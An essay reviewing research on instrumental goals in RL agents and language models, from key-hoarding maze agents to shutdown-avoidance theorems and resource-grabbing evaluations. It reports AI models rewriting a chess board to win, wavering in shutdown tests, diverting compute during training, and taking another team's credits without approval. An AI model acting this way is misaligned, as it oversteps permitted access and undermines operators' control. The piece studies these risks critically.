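Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came close to running the useless-resource test. Their agent explores a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it walks over, and if it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent is rewarded for opening chests but not for collecting keys, so keys matter only as a means of opening chests.

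The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so an agent did well by collecting all the keys it could find. The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps, then placed it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing this instead of opening the remaining chests.

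Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this goal was easier to learn because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests, and because more keys meant more reward in training.

Collecting spare keys reduces the agent's reward only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 steps lowers the value of the remaining chests by about 5 per cent. Chasing the inventory reduces the reward much more, because the agent loses those chests altogether. The researchers report that the agent's return was much lower in the test mazes, but they don't count the surplus keys, so it is hard to say how strong the habit of collecting them was.

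Another of their experiments shows why inspecting the network might not reveal whether gathering is a means or an end. In CoinRun, an agent runs through an obstacle course to a coin, which in training always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. The part of the network that predicts return gave its highest values near the wall, with or without a coin there, but the part that chooses actions had learned to keep moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got that far. A network might likewise predict high returns near minerals even though the agent's actions are directed at something else.

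A language model can also pick up keys it doesn't need, even without reinforcement learning on the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move through small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Fewer than 3 per cent of its moves were wrong, but three-quarters of those went towards the key.

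In a third grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The tendency to collect useless keys was fairly weak, since the model left the key alone in 83 per cent of runs once the door was gone. An agent can evidently treat a resource mainly as a means and still sometimes collect it when it has no use.

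### Shields after the monsters have gone

Soldiers in a war game are useful mostly because there is an enemy. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied a simpler form of protection in a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but when a monster hits an agent that has one, the monster and the shield both disappear. Each episode starts with five monsters, and a good player soon destroys them all, after which shields are useless.

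Shah and colleagues trained some agents in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, and others in episodes of 100 or 200 steps. They then tested every agent for 200 steps. The agents trained in short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. The agents trained in longer episodes picked up shields only about as often as an agent that moved at random. The results are averages over eight agents for each episode length, so the difference doesn't come from a single unusual training run.

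All these agents had the same reward, yet only some kept collecting protection they no longer needed. This makes it hard to predict from the reward alone whether an agent will treat soldiers as a means.

The agents trained on longer episodes pass the test, but they had already seen grids without monsters. They may have learned to go for shields when monsters are visible and for apples when they aren't. An agent could pass by following that rule without representing what shields do. A harder test would make shields useless in a way the agents hadn't seen, perhaps by keeping the monsters visible but walling them in.

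Results from CoinRun suggest that agents may need little experience to learn such a distinction. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had coins in random places, the agents became much better at going to the coin instead of the end of the level. A StarCraft II agent whose training included a few matches with worthless minerals might similarly learn to stop mining in them, so an experimenter would need to know what was in the training matches before drawing conclusions.

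Shah and colleagues' other gridworld directly rewards gathering a resource. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29 per cent with nine trees left, 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously and the grid never resets.

While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it was skilled, it cleared most of its grids completely and earned almost nothing for a long time. It then learned to leave trees alone when few remained, and its reward recovered. Only chopping earned points, so restraint was a means to reward. When the researchers reduced the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent cut down the last tree and never recovered. Further training can remove a harmful habit only if the agent can still earn some reward by behaving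 differently.

### Rewards that pay for the means

Designers of strategy-game agents often reward harvesting because it helps the agent win. Judged by that reward, the agent is right to treat harvesting as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward of this kind can produce the worst possible result.

Their example has three states. The common state has a true reward of 0 per step, the instrumental state −1, and the terminal state a large number *M*. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and arrives in the instrumental state. There it can stay, or move on to the terminal state, which leads back to the common state. A full round takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average, so an agent that always moves on earns

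$$\frac{M-1}{1/\varepsilon+2}$$

per step. With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 99 points in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step.

Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of *M*/20, or 5 points. A full round earns 105 points in 102 steps, slightly more than 1 per step, whereas staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The best policy for this reward is to stay there forever. Under the true reward, that policy earns −1 per step, the worst any policy can do. With these numbers, any reward above 0.99 points for the instrumental state has the same effect.

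The general result uses the value of a state, *V*<sub>∗</sub>, which is the total future reward that the best policy can expect from there, relative to its long-run average. The instrumental state has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal state comes next. Marklund and colleagues say that a mistaken reward *r̂* conflates reward and value if

$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants *c* (which is positive) and *k* only rescale and shift the reward, so they don't affect which policy is best. With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of about 2 per cent is enough to trap the agent. The theorem states that if β always stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the trap appears once *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

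The proof covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem elsewhere when two conditions hold: the agent can't often reach the states with high rewards, and it can often visit a promising state whose own reward is well below average. Victory in a war game meets the first condition because it ends the match. Harvesting meets the second only while there is something to harvest, so on a map with limited minerals the problem delays the agent but doesn't trap it permanently.

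Marklund and colleagues also discuss a real case in which other researchers trained agents to play Montezuma's Revenge using a reward learned from human feedback. The agent needs a key to finish the level and can reach it only by ladder. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

A second theorem gives one way this can happen. Suppose people compare two moves by how promising the resulting positions are, but the learning algorithm assumes they consider only the reward in those positions. Given enough comparisons, the learned reward then equals *V*<sub>∗</sub> plus a constant. A spectator who prefers the player with more mining bases, because that player will probably win, could teach an agent that mining bases are the goal. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem, even with *V*<sub>∗</sub> as the potential, because it leaves the best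 policy unchanged.

These results concern the best policy for a mistaken reward, but the agent in the key maze was trained with a correct reward. Its habit of collecting more keys than it needed came from the mazes it trained in. An agent might hoard for either reason, and its play alone wouldn't show which.

### Goals left over from earlier training

The best agents in Lux trained on a reward that included fuel before they trained on winning alone. Gathering fuel might have remained partly an end after the change. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how goals from one stage of training affect the next, although its mazes contain no resources.

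Brown and Young's agents use PPO to learn to find an object of a particular colour and shape. Reaching it earns 1 point and ends the episode, and every other step subtracts 0.1. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each on eight possible objects, for a total of 108 agents. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

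The agents mostly chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, though nothing in their training required it. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Features from the first stage of training still attracted agents after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, while the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise.

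To explain this, Brown and Young model an agent's goals with ten latent variables, hidden numbers that change during training. The value of an object with features φ is

$$v=\varphi\cdot S\,w$$

where *w* contains the latent variables. The matrix *S* sets how quickly training affects each feature and how much the agent confuses one feature with another. Training on an object changes *w* until the object's value reaches a fixed target. The table shows a simplified version with no confusion, equal learning speeds and a target of 1.

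| Training | Blue | Red | Cross | Value of a blue cross | Value of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Red cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the first stage, a red cross already has a value of 0.5 because of its shape, so red and cross each need to rise by only 0.25. Nothing reduces the value of blue. In this simplified case, the agent prefers its old goal to the one it just trained on.

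The full model fits 298 agents with a single set of 57 numbers. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Each agent had only one random seed, and all used the same type of network.

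No object in these mazes is a means to anything else, since an agent can't store it or use it to obtain another. The study therefore doesn't directly test whether agents keep gathering after it stops being useful. It does make it plausible that an agent first trained on a fuel reward would keep some attraction to fuel. But when an agent trains on its second goal with no other object in the maze, it never has to ignore the first. In Lux, training has an opportunity to correct the old goal, because the fuel is still on the map after the reward changes and a team that collects too much of it may lose to one that builds more cities.

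In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues that a means can become an end even if the agent is never directly rewarded for it. Many tasks involve seeking power, so training will repeatedly strengthen whatever in the network produces that behavior. He thinks there is a decent chance that the AI will then seek power for its own sake. One reader replied that this still sounded instrumental. If seeking power usually works, the reader suggested, an agent may be biased towards seeking too much of it, even when the task doesn't call for it.

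The behavior of the agent in the key maze is consistent with both a mild bias towards keys and the pursuit of keys as an end. The agent found its way through unfamiliar mazes to keys it couldn't use, so its habit was more flexible than a fixed series of moves. The two possibilities differ most when fetching a useless key has an obvious downside, such as losing a chest. An agent with a mild bias should then leave the key, while one that pursues keys as an end might still fetch it. The agent sometimes chased its own inventory, which suggests that it pursued keys as an end, but it may only have mistaken the pictures on the screen for keys in the maze.

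### A chess engine rewarded for advancing its king

The modified chess engine that won the 100-dollar bounty is a better example of a pure means. Stockfish, the original program, chooses a move by searching possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. Its scoring formula gave hand-picked values to features such as keeping bishops and connecting rooks. A programmer changed the formula to reward each step forward by the king, hoping to create fake games in which an early king march, normally a terrible opening, looked superior.

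The programmer recalled that the engine pushed its king forward immediately with a shallow search, but with a deep search it mostly attacked the other player and advanced the king only late in the game, which ruined the joke. Suppose the king can step forward now, but an enemy rook will soon drive it back. A search one move deep finds only the step. A deeper search may find that capturing the rook first leaves the king further forward at the end, even though the capture earns nothing.

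This is cleaner evidence than mining by an agent rewarded for resources, because mining earns reward directly and attacking in this chess game apparently did not. The scoring formula was the same at both search depths, so the change came from looking further ahead. The attacks could not be a habit from earlier training either, since the engine chooses its moves by search.

However, checkmate still had infinite value. The programmer believed only the king's progress remained in the scoring, but a deep search finds more checkmates, and an engine that finds one will attack to achieve it. The programmer also thought the engine protected its queen because the queen helped the king advance, but a queen is just as useful for giving checkmate.

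One participant suggested removing the value of checkmate, and the programmer agreed this was the right next step. Checkmating the opponent would then end the game and stop the engine's king from advancing further. The engine should therefore avoid checkmate until its king reaches the last row, just as an agent rewarded for each mineral has a reason to leave its rival alive.

The late king moves are weak evidence on their own. If the engine scores only the last position in each line of its search, advancing the king later in the line gives the same score as advancing it now. The account is also from memory, eight years after the event, although the programmer posted a sample game and a version that others could play against.

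Above all, the engine is designed to look ahead, so it could find an attack that helped its king without the trial and error that a policy gradient agent needs. The chess example therefore supports the idea that attacking can help achieve an unrelated goal, but not that an agent would learn to attack through reinforcement learning.

A simple control would be to run the engine at the same depth with no reward for the king. If it attacked just as often, checkmate would explain the attacks. Another test could remove the value of checkmate, add a small penalty for delay, and start from positions where the opponent has no pieces that can threaten the king. If the engine had been attacking to make the king's path safe, it should advance the king at once in these positions, however deeply it searches.

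## Whether the behaviour carries over beyond the game

A StarCraft II policy receives observations of the game and sends commands to its units, so it will never acquire anything outside StarCraft II. But if reinforcement learning produces agents that gather resources and protect themselves in a war game, it could also produce this behaviour in systems trained for other work.

### What a strategy game supplies

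Such behaviour is easier to find in strategy games than in many other settings because game designers make sure that resources are useful. A program that solves algebra problems, by contrast, has no use for a second processor once it has the answer. The games also offer few alternatives to competition. A StarCraft II agent can't buy minerals from its rival, ask for more time, or report that the map is too poor for the job, while an AI office assistant can do something like all of these.

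Defeat also ends the reward, which gives a game agent a reason to survive. A language model rewarded for one correct answer loses no reward if someone switches it off afterwards. Finally, game agents can learn through extensive trial and error. The teams in Lux played about five million matches before their workers began to coordinate, and nobody would let a system learn to run a company through trial and error on that scale. However, a system that can plan may need much less practice, so this last difference could shrink as AI improves.

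### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a more general argument about agents in situations they never met in training. They start from the fact that an agent's behaviour in training doesn't settle what its goal is. In training, the CoinRun agent always found its coin at the end of the level, so it could have been pursuing either the coin or the end of the level. They define the training-compatible goal set as every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available, and assume that the agent learns a goal picked at random from this set.

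They then give the agent a new situation in which one action shuts it down permanently. The shutdown state pays its reward once. An agent that keeps running may find a state it can revisit again and again, collecting a reward each time. The expected number of visits, discounted for delay, is

$$V=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf 1(s_t=s_{\text{rec}})\Big]$$

where the term **1** equals 1 when the agent is in the recurring state *s*<sub>rec</sub> and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent first arrives at step 50 and returns every 10 steps. Then *V* is 6.4 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.009 at γ = 0.9. The argument needs *V* to be above 1.

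Suppose a compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice. Let *S* be the reward of the shutdown state and *x* the reward of the recurring state. If no reward is negative, staying on is worth at least *Vx*. Since shutdown is better, *S* must be larger than *x*. If we swap the two rewards, staying on is worth at least *VS* and shutdown is worth only *x*, so the agent stays on.

Neither state occurred in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the goal is still compatible after the exchange. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours avoiding it, or *n* partners if *n* recurring states meet the condition on *V*. Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem then implies that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. This lower bound is only half with one recurring state but rises to 99 per cent with 99 such states.

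### The conditions in a single game

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions that the argument depends on. The table shows how well each one fits an agent that learned to gather minerals on one StarCraft II map and then receives a command that would switch it off.

| Assumption | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | doubtful, since it may have learned habits |
| Every compatible goal is equally likely | unlikely, since some goals are easier to learn |
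| States and actions are finite in number | yes |
| No reward is negative | yes for minerals gathered, no for changes in the Blizzard score |
| The discount factor is high | depends on the training settings |
| The agent can't return to states it met in training | yes on a new map, no on the old one |

The complete state of a match never recurs, because the clock runs and the mineral fields shrink. So *n* is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. For it to guarantee anything, the new situation would have to be able to continue indefinitely.

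A new map keeps the agent away from familiar states, as the theorem requires. But the less familiar the map is, the less reason there is to expect the agent to still play competently, let alone recognise what the shutdown command does.

The proof's exchange of rewards may also count some goals that training has ruled out. In training, a StarCraft II agent could have reached many positions but never did. If one of them carried a huge reward, mining would not have been the best way to play, so a goal with that reward would not be compatible with training.

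Turner, whose theorems the argument extends, objected to the first assumption because he thought some ordinary trained networks clearly don't learn a reward function and maximise it. Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong and might fail, but knew of no better formalism for goals. Another participant replied that a network needn't contain anything like a reward function, as long as it acts as if it were maximising one. This reply helps only if the reward function still fits when the situation changes, and one that fits everything the agent did on one map may not predict what it does on another.

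Even if all six assumptions hold, the theorem supports only half of Turner's prediction, that agents will avoid shutdown. It gives no reason to expect them to gather resources.

### Instrumental answers during language-model training

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks that test for six kinds of behaviour, including a model evading shutdown, running copies of itself and deceiving people. Another language model judges whether each answer contains instrumental reasoning.

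*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then from comparisons between answers. Reinforcement learning came last, with rewards for results that a program could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems.

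| Stage of training | Tasks with an instrumental answer |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting point. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5 per cent after imitation to 22.4 per cent in the final version, but Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the stages in between.

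The figures are rough. A single task changes the smaller model's rate by 1.3 percentage points, and the paper gives different p-values for the same test in its abstract (0.015) and its main text (0.009), though both are below the usual threshold of 0.05. A second judge model agreed with the first on 69 per cent of answers on average, but on only 55 per cent at the peak, which is little better than chance. If later versions reasoned for longer, the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer may also have cut off some answers before they reached a plan.

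These results resemble the game results only in how they are described, because the incentives differ. A StarCraft II agent may lose future income when the enemy destroys its base, but a model solving a maths problem gets no reward for running extra copies of itself. Alparslan and colleagues similarly suggest that such training gives little direct incentive to acquire resources. The early rise is therefore not evidence for Turner's prediction, nor is the later fall evidence against it.

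### When an empty budget ends the task

In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study a situation much closer to a war game. An agent has a budget *b* that rises and falls with its rewards, and the task ends when the budget reaches zero. Since the agent can't lose more than it has, a reward *R* changes its total by

$$\tilde R=\max(-b,\,R)$$

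In the simplest example, the agent starts with 1 dollar. Each round it can take a silver coin, which always pays 1 dollar, or flip a gold coin, which wins or loses 10 dollars with equal probability. A player who can pay the full loss gains nothing on average from the gold coin. An agent with 1 dollar, however, can lose only that dollar and any future rounds.

With three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an average final budget of 6.88 dollars if the agent plays as well as possible afterwards, compared with 6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, an early exit costs more. An agent that takes silver every time ends with 11 dollars, while one that flips gold first and then takes nine silver coins averages 10.

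An agent that earns nothing after ruin is therefore cautious when it has a long future, but may gamble when it has little money and little time. This qualifies Turner's expectation that agents will try to survive. A StarCraft II agent with three soldiers left and a minute to play might do best to risk them all on a raid. The agent is indifferent to losses beyond what it has, but the person who deployed it may not be. The agent's best choice is bad for that person if they owe the other 9 dollars after a losing flip.

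Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin game to five language models. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They chose gold when the game lasted three rounds and silver when it lasted ten. The two non-reasoning models chose silver in both games. When told to think as little as possible, the reasoning models chose silver in the short game too. The researchers present these results as an illustration, not as quantitative evidence.

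The incentive is the same as in the war games, because an eliminated agent earns nothing more. But the models could work out the behaviour by calculation, since the prompt stated the rules and told them to maximise their expected returns. A policy gradient agent would have to go broke many times to learn it.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt doesn't tell agents to survive. They use 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and die when they run out. Leaving out the goal removes one hint, but a language model has still learned about starvation from its training text, so it might forage in this test without any reward having taught it to.

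### Anecdotes and leading prompts

An agent also reportedly diverted computing capacity during a training run for ROME, a model for multi-step software tasks that its developers describe in *Let It Flow* (2025). A single incident can show that this behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs or how its frequency differs between agents.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) make this complaint about the whole field of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, but her trainers hadn't worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers were unconsciously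 prompting the right signs.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on language models. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although the model may just have played badly. They do accept its finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. In some shutdown tests, researchers tell a model to complete its task and also to let itself be shut down, then treat wavering as a danger sign. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without anyone considering it dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues praise some studies for good controls and don't claim that scheming is impossible.

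InstrumentalEval is open to the same criticism. One prompt includes an instruction to describe a plan, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". Another includes a warning that the boss may replace the model if the project looks likely to fail. Alparslan and colleagues found that differences in wording accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. But an invitation to act secretly could make the behaviour more common at every stage of training without changing the trend, so this result is little help in estimating how often models would behave this way without one.

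### A shortcut with and without a use

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, answer several of these objections by changing one condition at a time. In their seven tasks, an agent does ordinary work in a computer terminal and can follow an official procedure or take a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run short of credits, and the agent can either reduce the load and request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. The prompt never mentions the shortcut. A program checks what the agent did, so the main results don't depend on anyone interpreting the agent's reasoning.

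Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions and took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). The table covers six conditions with 210 runs each. Its middle four counts are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

| Status of the shortcut | Official route | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | open | 4 |
| Forbidden, with success described as critical | open | 4 |
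| Unclear rules | open | 14 |
| Allowed and useful | open | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | open | 1 |
| Forbidden | blocked | 37 |

The drop from 17 runs to 1 is the most relevant result. Permission was the same in both conditions, so the models apparently took the shortcut because it helped. The maze agent, by contrast, kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

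Blocking the official route had the largest effect. A review of transcripts confirmed 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. The apple gatherers likewise attacked more when apples were scarce. Even with the route blocked, the models left the shortcut unused in more than four-fifths of runs. When the cloud budget was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

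The behaviour was also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 cases. A general pressure towards acquiring resources should have produced a more even spread.

This language-model result is the closest to the games in mechanism, because the behaviour depends on whether it helps with something else. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested finished models and didn't vary their training. The models could have learned to take shortcuts from reinforcement learning, from human writing, or from an emphasis on completing whatever a user requests. Taking 500 credits to finish a job is also far less serious than the permanent disempowerment that concerns Thorstad, and a cloud budget gives a model far less power than the near-absolute level at which *Will artificial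 agents pursue power by default?* finds instrumental convergence most predictive.

A closer counterpart to the game experiments would be to train two copies of a language model on the same jobs, with spare credits useful to one copy and worthless to the other. Researchers could then give both copies unfamiliar jobs, some where credits help and some where they don't. If the copy trained with useful credits took more than the other only where they helped, training would have taught it to use resources as a means to an end. If it took more on every job, it would have learned a habit like the maze agent's. If the two copies behaved alike, researchers would need an explanation other than the usefulness of credits in training.
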